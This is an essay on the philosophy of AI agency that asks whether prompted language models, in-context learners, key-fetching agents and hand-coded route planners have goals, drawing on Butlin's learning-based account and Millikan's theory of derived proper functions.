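# Goals Without a Training History: Prompts, In-Context Learning and Hand-Built Planners

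## Four kinds of goal with no training history of their own

Etiological accounts of functions or goals hold that what a thing is for, or what it aims at, depends on how it came to exist or persist. They originated in the philosophy of biology, where they explain how a gland or a wing can have a purpose although nobody designed it. Philosophers of mind adopted them to explain how a mental state can be about something and can also be mistaken. More recently, they have been applied to artificial intelligence, because in machine learning, as in natural selection, features of a system persist or change according to their effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses this resemblance to distinguish trained systems that have goals from those that do not.

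Some artificial systems appear to pursue goals that did not come from selection or learning. A language model starts work on a request that nobody has made before. A hand-written route-finding program looks for a route to its destination the first time it runs. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on a history of selection or learning must either deny that these are goals or find that history somewhere less obvious.

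### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out that a heart starts to form in the embryo before there is any blood, so its own pumping cannot help explain why it is there. Many writers therefore look to earlier hearts. Those hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and that is why there are hearts now. Their thumping made no such contribution. Pumping is a selected effect, meaning an effect of earlier instances of a trait that explains why the trait is there today. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is to produce its selected effect.

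The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reproduces a more exact definition that Karen Neander gave in 1991: the function of an item in an organism is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, directly or through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. Philosophers disagree about how far back to look. Penguin flippers, for example, are not for flying, although they descend from forelimbs that selection shaped for flight. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith handle such cases by counting only recent selection.

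Selection in this sense need not involve genes. David Papineau and Fred Dretske accepted that learning within a single life can confer functions. Justin Garson argued for a looser notion, differential retention, in which some items in a population last longer than others because of their effects, without reproducing. Butlin applies this idea to neural networks. Training preserves the combinations of settings that have the right effects and changes the rest, so the features that survive training can have functions, as hearts do.

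### A part's function and a system's goal

The function of a part or trait is what it is supposed to do, whether or not it does it. A goal is an outcome that a whole system pursues and by which its actions can count as successful or not. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers, since we can sensibly ask what they are for but not what their goal is. Butlin gives the examples of a glacier, which acts on its surroundings but is not subject to any standard of success, and a heart, which can perform its function better or worse but is not an agent with aims of its own.

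The goal of a single piece of behaviour can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Larry Wright, who gave the first developed philosophical defence of etiological theories, held that the goal of this movement is a constant level of light and that its function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, though Wright's distinction still holds. Light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but the benefit is more likely to be something that varies with light intensity, such as safety from predators.

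So a theory of functions does not automatically yield a theory of goals. Butlin thinks that history can ground both, but that goals require a special kind of learning, in which information about how present outputs affect later rewards guides changes to the system. Tugby instead argues in *Teleology* that functions ultimately depend on goals, and he grounds many cases of goal-directedness in the powers of things rather than their past.

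### Why anyone appeals to the past

Defining a system's goal as whatever end state it reliably reaches is too broad, because it would give a goal to a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side it is released. Ernest Nagel proposed stricter conditions on behaviour. On his view, a goal-directed system can reach its end by different paths and from different starting points, and it makes internal adjustments to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel still needed an extra condition, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure, to exclude processes like the marble's that follow from simple physical law. Okasha also concludes that actual behaviour in general leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. The marble's path, for example, doesn't settle whether its goal is to reach the lowest point, reach the centre of the bowl or lie still.

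Requiring a selection history rules out some supposed goals. No marble exists because earlier marbles reached the bottom of bowls, so reaching the bottom is not a selected effect of marbles, and an etiologist can deny that it is their goal without adding a condition on behaviour.

History also provides a standard that a system can fail to meet. A diseased pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it counts as malfunctioning. Robert Cummins's rival approach identifies a part's function with what it contributes to the capacities of a larger system. On that approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood simply lacks the function of doing so. The selected-effects theorist avoids this result, because what ancestral hearts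 did doesn't depend on how well a present heart performs. The standard is descriptive and doesn't imply that a heart *ought* to pump in any moral sense. An adequate theory of goals must also allow for failure. If a salmon swims towards the stream of its birth after the stream has dried up, the theory must still count the stream as its goal.

These are good reasons for wanting more than a record of what a system actually does, but weaker reasons for thinking that only history will do. Okasha suggests looking for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. A system can represent the stream even when the stream doesn't exist. However, many philosophers explain representation in terms of selected functions, so this approach may still depend on history.

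### What training fixes and what the context adds

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In its basic training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable next time. Over an enormous quantity of text, these small adjustments produce a fluent model. Butlin stresses that during this training the model's outputs have no effect on what it reads next.

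Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or carries out tasks and a numerical reward determines how its weights change. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained this way to favour responses that people judged to be good. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training models to reason and use tools, which gives an etiologist more training history to appeal to.

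The weights of a finished model stay fixed while people use it. Producing text requires only a forward pass, which computes an output from the input and the weights. Changing the weights takes a separate backward pass from the error or reward to each weight. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this step as computationally demanding, and developers do not normally run it during use. Whatever a user supplies goes into the prompt, which the model re-reads on every request and does not retain afterward, as Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*. There are experimental exceptions. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* proposes a design that would write such material into the weights, and in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights.

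The text that a model reads while running is its context. It includes the instructions, any examples, the results of tools that the model has called, and the model's own earlier output. A change in the model's behaviour that comes from the context, while the weights stay fixed, is in-context learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gives a compact notation for the case in which the context records past attempts and their rewards:

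C_t = (φ(τ_1, r_1), φ(τ_2, r_2), …, φ(τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1}))

Here τ_i is the sequence of steps in attempt i, r_i is the reward it earned, and φ turns the pair into text. The model's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action, is π_θ(· | q, C_t), where q is the task description and θ is the model's weights. As attempts accumulate, C_t grows and the policy changes, but θ stays fixed.

The history of selection lies behind θ. A goal that enters through q or C_t may be a few seconds old.

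### One marked square, four systems

A simple navigation task makes the cases easy to compare. The system occupies a cell marked A in a square grid of open cells and walls, and heads for a cell marked G, moving one cell at a time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave tasks of this sort to GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, with the grid written as rows of symbols. The grids were 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

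**The prompted model.** The prompt explains the symbols and instructs the model to go from A to G in as few steps as possible. Reaching G is therefore a prompted goal, meaning one stated in the instructions. Training shaped the model's ability to read such a prompt and, very probably, its tendency to follow instructions, but it did not single out this square as the goal. Arghal and colleagues generated their grids at random, and the model's weights are the same wherever G is.

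**The model that infers its target.** Here the context contains records of earlier walks through the grid instead of an instruction and the letter G. Only reaching one particular cell earns a reward, and the model has to work out from the records where to go. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) includes an experiment in a dark room of 10 × 10 cells, any of which can be the hidden target. The training data covered 80 of the 100 possible targets, with 1,000 random walks and 1,000 expert walks for each, or 160,000 walks in all. The researchers kept the other 20 targets for testing. Training therefore shaped the general skill of finding a rewarded cell from a record of walks, but no walk in the training data had a test cell as its target. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a model that had one path to the goal in its context sometimes reached the goal by a shortcut instead of copying that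 path.

**The agent that fetches a key.** An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, with each result added to its context before the next choice. A locked door stands between A and G, and a key lies elsewhere in the grid. The prompt gives reaching G as the only goal and describes how keys and doors work. Before moving, the agent writes that it should get the key first, then heads away from G to get it. Getting the key is a self-set goal, meaning one that the agent adopts during the task without anyone giving it that goal.

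Arghal and colleagues built grids with keys and doors, and their model reached G in all 100 runs. But their prompt tells the model to fetch the key if a door blocks the path, so the key was already part of the prompted task. For fetching the key to be a goal the model set itself, the prompt would have to omit that line. Training on human writing presumably led the model to associate keys with doors, and further training may have led it to divide tasks into steps, but no stage of training involved this key in this grid. The most visible trace of the new goal is a sentence in the agent's earlier output.

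**The route planner.** A programmer writes a search program and enters the coordinates of G. A standard method is A*, which Arghal and colleagues used to compute the best routes against which they scored their model. For each cell n that it considers, the program calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. In a grid the estimate can be the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between n and the target, ignoring walls. The program repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total until it arrives at G. This hand-built planner has no weights and no training, and earlier runs leave no mark on later ones. One could find selection of a sort in its background, since programmers go on using A* because it finds short routes. That would concern the method. The particular target is just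 a pair of numbers that somebody entered.

### The answers open to an etiologist

Is G, or the key, really a goal of these systems, and if it is, what makes it one?

An etiologist can deny it, as Butlin does for planners that use a model of the environment supplied by a programmer. Butlin argues that these planners do not learn and have little autonomy, so the capacity to plan is not enough to make them agents. Butlin also accepts that a chance duplicate of a living person would not at first be an agent, because it would have no past. On this view, the planner's target belongs to the programmer or to the user who typed it in. The denial is harder to defend for the prompted model, which has a long history of training, though not one that concerned this square.

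Deriving the goal from an older function is more natural for that model. Biology has the same difficulty with novelty. An immune system can produce an antibody against an infection that the species has never met, and biologists still want to give the antibody a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biological teleology presents Ruth Millikan's notion of a derived proper function, which a new product inherits from whatever produced it, as a response to such cases. If training gave a model the function of carrying out instructions, then reaching G might become a derived function when the model is instructed to do it. The planner has no trained function, so a derivation for it would have to start from its maker.

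Another strategy is to look for selection that has gone unnoticed. Garson's differential retention doesn't require reproduction and can operate within a lifetime. Something similar may happen within the context, where some ways of acting persist because earlier attempts brought rewards, while others drop out. The model that infers its target is the obvious candidate. But when the context is a single typed instruction, there are no earlier attempts, so such a process has very little to select from.

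The remaining possibility is to stop using history as the test. A behavioural criterion attributes goals based on what a system does or would do, such as whether it still heads for G after a wall is moved. A mechanistic criterion requires a represented target inside the system that steers its choice of actions. The planner could meet this criterion more easily than any of the language models, because its target is readable in its code. Either criterion would have to do what history was supposed to do, which is to avoid attributing a goal to the marble and to allow for a goal that the system never reaches.

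## Strict historical accounts: a goal requires learning or selection

Butlin does not count planners as agents. This follows from a general theory on which a system has goals only if it came to produce its outputs through a particular kind of learning. Butlin also holds that all and only agents have goals, so a system without that kind of learning is not an agent. The theory modifies one by Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought and that thought gets this role through learning. Both are theories of minimal agency, meant to distinguish the simplest agents from things that are not agents, and they leave out much of what is distinctive about human action, such as reflecting on one's own motives.

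### Dretske's conditions for action

As Butlin presents Dretske's theory, an output of type B is an action when an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

1. R-states correlate with some feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one, finds it palatable, and gradually learns to eat red pellets selectively. The visual state now causes pecking because it occurred with red pellets during learning. If it had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets. The third condition matters most here because it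 makes what the state represents part of the explanation for the bird's behavior.

Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, a program gives it an image, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. Eventually, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved the weights behind this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet satisfies all three conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying images, but having a function is not enough for agency, since the heart has a function and is not an agent.

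Dretske would have objected to the example for another reason. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because an artificial thing could not be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks a few years earlier.

### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the screen's pixels, chooses joystick moves and gets changes in the game score as its reward. Nobody tells it which move was correct. Its moves also affect what it sees next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one image has no effect on the next. A move may earn no points and still be the only way to reach a part of the game where points are available, so DQN has to learn what its moves lead to.

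It does this by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the learning algorithm calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's current estimate of the value of the best move available next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the move turned out better than estimated, and the algorithm raises its estimate of that move's value.

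Suppose a game starts in a corridor. Taking a coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Going left earns nothing but leads to a room where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the old value. If the system happens to go left and open the chest in three successive games, the values change as follows.

| Game | Error for going left | New value of going left | Error for opening the chest | New value of opening the chest |
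|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first game, the value of going left stays at 0, because the system has not yet learned that the room is worth anything. By the second game, opening the chest has a value of 5, so the error for going left is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its value rises to 2.25. The value of taking the coin can never exceed 1, so from then on a system that picks the action with the highest value will go left, giving up an immediate reward of 1 for a later reward of 10.

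Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction. This leads to a new definition, on which an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must function to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over an episode.

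Algorithms other than DQN's can also meet the definition. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then favours the actions with the best averages. It never represents which state an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because the totals reflect how actions affect later states. Learning from reward is not sufficient. A system that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts also learns from reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, and Butlin says such systems are not generally agents.

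The same history is supposed to supply a standard of success. Persisting because of one's effects isn't enough to supply one. In Christopher Boorse's example, gas escaping from a leaking hose poisons everyone who comes to mend it, so the leak lasts because of its effects, but it has no function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea in treating natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of functions, partly because both build complex features that bring about outcomes robustly, but doesn't offer a general theory that excludes the leak. Goals require the more specific history that DQN has. The whole system interacts with the environment over an episode, so when later reward explains the system's outputs, the resulting standard applies to the whole system.

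### A planner, a copy and a frozen agent

The route planner fails Butlin's definition because it learned nothing. Butlin counts R-Max as an agent, although it also plans. R-Max learns tables of what each action leads to and what reward each state brings, then searches ahead through them for the most rewarding sequence of actions. So under this definition, two programs could hold the same map, run the same search and choose the same route, but only the one that had learned its map would have a goal.

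Butlin also denies that a copy of a trained agent is itself an agent, even if it behaves just like the original. Engineers can make such a copy by recording what the agent does in each state and using supervised learning to train a second network to respond in the same way. This training compares each output with a recorded answer and takes no account of what the output leads to. Instrumental value shaped the recordings, but it played no part in how the copy learned from them. This matters for language models because their basic training also consists of matching text that agents produced.

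Butlin still counts a system as an agent after it stops learning, as happens when engineers train it until it performs well enough and then fix its policy. Butlin sees some attraction in defining agency as the capacity to learn, which would mean that the system stops being an agent at that moment, but prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history. A frozen DQN still moves left because of what it learned, so it is still an agent. By the same reasoning, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

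### Reasoning in the moment

A different account of action would look at how a system makes its current choice, such as whether it compares the expected results of several options. The system would then not need a long history to count as acting, and the account would avoid the awkward verdict on the chance duplicate of a person. Butlin replies that such an account has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning about a given input, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons, and DQN has more in common with systems that search ahead.

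This reply shows that reasoning in the moment is not necessary for action, but it doesn't show that such reasoning is insufficient. One could hold that DQN has a goal because of how it learned and that the planner has one because of how it chooses. Some of Butlin's own wording is compatible with this view. The paper's conclusion says that an agent's dispositions must arise from learning or reasoning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also argues that reinforcement learners that search forward through a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The planner searches forward too. The separate requirement that learning be involved excludes it, so that requirement needs its own defence.

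### Why learning, and not design or evolution?

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), Daniel Dennett pressed Dretske on why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer produced an internal state that tracks the environment and causes suitable behaviour. One answer is that without the learning requirement there would be far too many agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season.

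Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. It is also weaker against Butlin's definition than against Dretske's. If learning were optional under Butlin's definition, the planner would count as an agent, but the requirement of instrumental behaviour would still exclude the thermostat, which does not choose between courses of action based on what they make possible later.

The better reply appeals to autonomy. Butlin takes the relevant sense from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, where an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew, or more generally from the information that went into its initial form. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends a similar idea in terms of control. In one of his examples, an attacker shows an arrow before each move to the left or right, and a defending program must block it by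 moving the same way. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. It learns how to respond to them because its learning rule strengthens the responses that bring reward. Räz argues that as the program learns, it acquires control and its designers give up control. If a programmer had written in the right response to each arrow, the program would have blocked just as well, but the programmer would have matched the arrows to the moves.

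This makes a good case that learned behaviour belongs to the system in a way that programmed behaviour does not. The case is weaker for goals, because in these examples the designers still decide what counts as success. DQN's engineers made the game score its reward, much as the programmer entered the coordinates of G. DQN found its own way to score points, but it did not choose to seek them. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts that learning matters for autonomy and follows Butlin in requiring learned sensitivity to instrumental value for planning. But Dung treats autonomy, planning and goal-directedness as separate dimensions of agency, and attributes goals in a minimal sense whenever this helps predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, a chess program can have the goal of capturing the queen, whatever its history.

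Evolution is harder to exclude than design. Natural selection favours animals according to how they fare over their whole lives, so an instinct to store food can spread because of a benefit that comes months later. This resembles Monte Carlo control, which credits an action with the total reward that followed it. If that method is sensitive enough to instrumental value, it is not obvious why natural selection isn't. Butlin acknowledges that the learning requirement needs more justification, but grants it to Dretske to concentrate on instrumental value, and leaves the application to animals and plants as a test for later work.

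### From next-word prediction to multi-step tasks

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. A model in use reads its own earlier output, so choosing words for their later effects could be useful. But during training its outputs never affected its inputs, so it had no opportunity to learn to do this. The LessWrong forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly reports that existing models trained purely to predict do not visibly take actions that would make their later predictions more accurate.

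Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps supplies what was missing. For example, a model being trained to repair software opens a file, edits a line, runs a test and reads the error message before deciding what to do next. The reward depends on whether the program works at the end. Opening the file earns no reward by itself, but training can reinforce it because it tends to lead to a successful repair. In the simplest version of the method, the training program makes every step of a successful attempt more probable, which is similar to Monte Carlo control. A model trained this way should therefore count as an agent by Butlin's 2022 standard. Given the verdict on frozen systems, it is no objection that the model's weights stay fixed in use.

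Some people who work on AI risk dislike this vocabulary. *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, another forum post, argues that routinely calling every product of reinforcement learning an agent assumes we know which training methods produce agentic systems. It recommends the neutral word "policy". Butlin gives a reason for using "agent", but it supports only minimal agency, which a very small game-playing system can also have.

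Butlin returned to the subject in *The agency in language agents*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they select outputs by querying language models. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about the later paper, reports that Butlin now defines an agent as an entity that can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. Such an entity uses information about goals to change itself so that it is more likely to act in ways that serve those goals over several steps.

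The slides report Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system. A chatbot with no training beyond next-word prediction is a borderline case, depending on how systematically it learns within the context. A chatbot further trained by reinforcement learning from human judgements qualifies, with the reservation that it was trained on single prompts rather than whole conversations. Multi-step training partly removes that reservation, because one episode can include many actions and their results. Butlin also accepts the 25 simulated townspeople that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each is a language model with a store of memories, a routine for reflecting on them and an explicit list of goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve.

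The townspeople's goals were in their prompts, and Butlin grants that systems that represent goals explicitly are a step closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learners are. But representing a goal and acting on it may still fall short of desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man with an inner state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin takes the case to show that desires normally have a richer role. They figure in practical reasoning, and people acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them cohere, whereas the designers fixed the townspeople's goals.

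### The marked square again

Even if multi-step training makes a language model an agent, reaching G may not be one of its goals. DQN's engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one when they trained it on another, so its goal during play was the one its training had rewarded. A language model trains on many different tasks and then receives a new one, in this case reaching G, that its training didn't include. The tendencies that survive such training are those that brought reward across the whole range of tasks. They could give the model a general goal, such as completing whatever task it receives or helping users, an example from Butlin's abstract for a forthcoming chapter on desire in AI.

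A defender of the strict view can answer that the relevant history is never about particular cases. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets doesn't need a separate history for each new pellet, and reaching G may likewise be a new instance of something the model has learned to do. The comparison is only partly fair. All red pellets look much the same to the bird and call for the same response, whereas a request to reach G and a request to repair a program have little in common except that someone made them, and what counts as success depends on the words of each request. Training may explain why the model does what it is told, but only the prompt specifies that it should go to G.

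The key is an easier case for Butlin's account. Multi-step training rewards models for steps that make later success possible, such as fetching a key to open a door. Butlin can therefore count fetching the key as an action, performed for its instrumental value, without having to say that the key is a further goal.

Butlin also says the theory is not meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind when acting, or how an animal's goal-directed behaviour differs from its habits. DQN, for example, can have the goal of a high score while storing only the values of individual moves, without representing the outcome those moves are for. By contrast, a language model that has just read an instruction to reach G has the outcome stated in its context. That outcome may guide every step, although no reward in training was ever attached to that square. A strict etiologist would need a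 further argument to deny that the model has G as a goal in the sense the theory leaves out, and Butlin does not offer one.

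## Deriving a new goal from an older function

In Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, a mechanism can have the function of producing something that bears a certain relation to something else. Past selection determines the relation, and the present situation supplies the other thing. If the theory applies to language models, training determines the relation and the prompt supplies the other thing. An etiologist can then accept that reaching square G is a goal of the prompted model, even though its training never involved that square.

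Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) describes, roughly, two ways an item can have a proper function. If the item is a copy of earlier ones, like a heart, its selected effects are its direct proper functions. An item can also have a derived proper function, even if nothing like it has existed before. It gets this function from whatever produced it, if the producer has that function and, in the circumstances, normally performs it by making an item of this kind.

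### The chameleon and the bee

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains the steps with Millikan's own examples. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism that rearranges its pigments. The function of this mechanism is not to produce green or any other particular colour but to produce a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. This is a relational proper function. It is also a direct one, because earlier chameleons had the same mechanism and survived partly because it matched their backgrounds. (Roloff assumes for the sake of the example that colour change is for camouflage, although it may also be a social signal.)

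When the chameleon climbs onto a green leaf, the leaf becomes the adaptor, the thing its colour now has to match. The pigment mechanism acquires the adapted proper function of turning the skin green. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, point out that the background might be a shade of yellow that no ancestral chameleon ever met. Without any further selection, the mechanism would then have the function of producing that yellow, even though no ancestor ever produced it.

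The resulting pattern on the skin is a new thing with no ancestors of its own, so it has no direct function. But it is supposed to hide the chameleon from predators, because the mechanism that made it is supposed to hide the chameleon by making such patterns. Roloff reconstructs Millikan's account of this inheritance in three clauses. If m is the producer and m* is its product, then m* has the effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

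1. F1 and F2 are both proper functions of m.
2. m performs F2 by first performing F1, so that F2 lies further along the chain of effects.
3. The explanation of how m produced m* approximates, to some undefined degree, a Normal explanation of how m performs F1.

"Normal", with a capital N, refers to how the mechanism typically worked when it succeeded in the past. For the chameleon on the leaf, F1 is turning the skin green and F2 is hiding the animal.

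Because of the second clause, a product inherits only the functions that its producer performs by making it. The producer may also have functions that it performs separately, just as a waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and keep it afloat but don't do one by doing the other.

The honeybee's waggle dance shows that a product can inherit new and old functions together. A bee that has found nectar returns and performs a dance whose form corresponds to the nectar's location. The mechanism behind the dance has two relational functions, to produce a dance that corresponds to the source and to send other bees there. It also has the function of bringing in nectar, and this function is the same on every occasion. If today's source lies to the southeast, the mechanism has the adapted functions of producing one particular dance and sending bees southeast. The dance inherits both the function of sending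 bees southeast, which may be new, and the older function of bringing in nectar.

Bees can communicate only a narrow range of things in this way, but other relational functions are much less restricted. Roloff suggests that people have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, such a mechanism acquires the function of producing a concept for collecting information about democracies, although democracy played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

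### The prompt as an adaptor

Roloff does not discuss prompts. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's theory to the meanings of the words that language models produce, not to the models' goals. Applying the theory to goals requires a function that training could have given the model and that leaves something for the prompt to specify.

Training with human feedback suggests a candidate for the older function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how developers choose a set of prompts and have the model produce several outputs for each. Human workers rank these outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high predicted rankings. The rankings depend on the prompt. A good bread recipe should rank high as an answer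 to a request for one and low as an answer to a question about tax. A relation between outputs and prompts therefore explains why the surviving weights were kept, and a plausible first description of it is that the output does what the prompt asks.

Millikan's theory is hard to apply to a trained network because her direct functions belong to things that descend from earlier copies, and training adjusts a single network. Roloff replies that the rest of the theory doesn't depend on copying. If differential retention can ground functions, as Garson holds, then some of those functions will be relational, and adapted and derived functions will follow as before. An etiologist who wants to treat instruction following this way must therefore count retention during training as a source of functions.

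If it does, the instruction to go from A to G is an adaptor. While it is present, the trained mechanism has the adapted function of getting the agent to G, even if no earlier instruction mentioned that square. Changing the instruction changes the function without changing the weights, just as moving the chameleon changes the colour its skin should be.

This makes reaching G something a mechanism is supposed to bring about, but a goal belongs to the whole system. Millikan's theory offers a way to connect the two, since it holds that purposes and intentions have proper functions that coincide with their explicit contents. An intention to reach G would have the function of getting its owner to G. In a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a plan that steers its moves, whether written down or only represented internally.

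Suppose the model writes a list of moves leading to G and then follows it. This plan has the derived function of getting the agent to G if all three clauses hold. First, training must have given the model the functions of making a plan that fits the instruction and of achieving the outcome the instruction asks for. Multi-step training could do this by rewarding attempts in which a suitable plan led to a completed task. Second, the model must achieve the outcome by making the plan, which rules out a plan written afterward for show. Third, the model must have arrived at the plan in roughly the way it did when it succeeded in training, by reading the instruction and the grid.

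A subgoal such as fetching the key works in much the same way as the bee's dance.

| | Honeybee | Agent facing a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Relational functions of the producer | Make a dance that corresponds to a source of nectar; send other bees there | Write a subgoal that is a step towards the requested outcome; achieve it |
| Adaptor | The source to the southeast | The instruction to reach G, together with the locked door |
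| Adapted functions of the producer | Make this dance; send bees southeast | Write "get the key first"; get the key |
| Product | The dance | The written sentence |
| Derived functions of the product | Send bees southeast; bring in nectar | Make the agent get the key; get the agent to G |

This account of the key is fuller than Butlin's, which treats fetching it as an action with instrumental value. Here, the sentence "get the key first" has its own standard of success. An agent that picks up the key and then stands still has done part of what the sentence was for, but it hasn't achieved the further goal that made the key worth having.

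The derivation has to stop somewhere, however. In training, completing a task led to a reward. If earning reward is a further function of the trained mechanism, then by the first two clauses every plan it makes also has that function, even after training ends and there is no reward to earn. An etiologist can answer that reward is like reproductive success in biology, which functions contribute to but which is not itself a function. *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* offers a more drastic solution, which is to deny that a trait's more distant effects are functions and treat them as benefits that normally follow when the trait does its job. But this would also leave the second clause with nothing to pass on, since an inherited function is always a more distant effect than making the product.

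### Varying the goal in training

The application depends on training having selected for a relation between goal and action, and good performance in training doesn't show that it did. If a situation always comes with the same goal in training, a model can get the same reward by doing what the goal requires or by doing what usually works in that situation. If it learned only the second, the prompt would not have the role of an adaptor.

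In *EVOKE* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues devised a training method that distinguishes between them. They take a point partway through a task and change the goal, while keeping the situation, the record of earlier steps and the available actions the same. On a checkout page, for example, the right action is to place the order if the goal is to buy now, but to return to the cart if the goal is to change the selection. They carry out each candidate action, and another language model judges from the results which goals it advances. They then train the agent to rank the actions that advance a given goal above those that don't.

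The researchers tested the method on a small language model playing text-based household games. The model succeeded 91.8% of the time in games it had not seen. Training with the same ranking method but only the original goals gave a success rate of 82.8%, or 85.9% when the researchers repeated the data to match the number of updates. Training the model to imitate the right actions under the alternative goals, without ranking them above the wrong ones, gave 84.3%.

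A more direct test of what changed used 812 pairs of goals, which the researchers built from the unseen games. The two goals in each pair shared a situation and history but required different actions. Before this training, the model chose correctly under both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that would have been right for the other goal. After training, it made this error in 6.4% of its decisions.

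For an etiologist, EVOKE is a clear case of selection for a relation. The training penalised actions that were usual in a situation but wrong for the stated goal, so habit alone cannot explain which changes to the model survived. Ordinary training may also select for the relation, though the case is less clear, because repeating the original-goal data reduced habitual errors without ever varying the goal within a situation. Neither result shows how wide the relation is. A model could learn to act on whatever household goal it receives without learning to act on instructions in general, in which case an instruction to repair a program would not be an adaptor for it.

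### Where the relation gives out

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a contrasting case. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that the function of such a model is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that feedback training can add the task of responding appropriately to prompts. Prediction is also relational, because the right prediction depends on the preceding text. So an instruction to go to G is still an adaptor for this model, but only for the function of continuing the text. If the instruction would most probably be followed by a list of further instructions, as in a book of exercises, the model is supposed to produce that list. Reaching G is not its function, even if it happens to write a correct list of moves.

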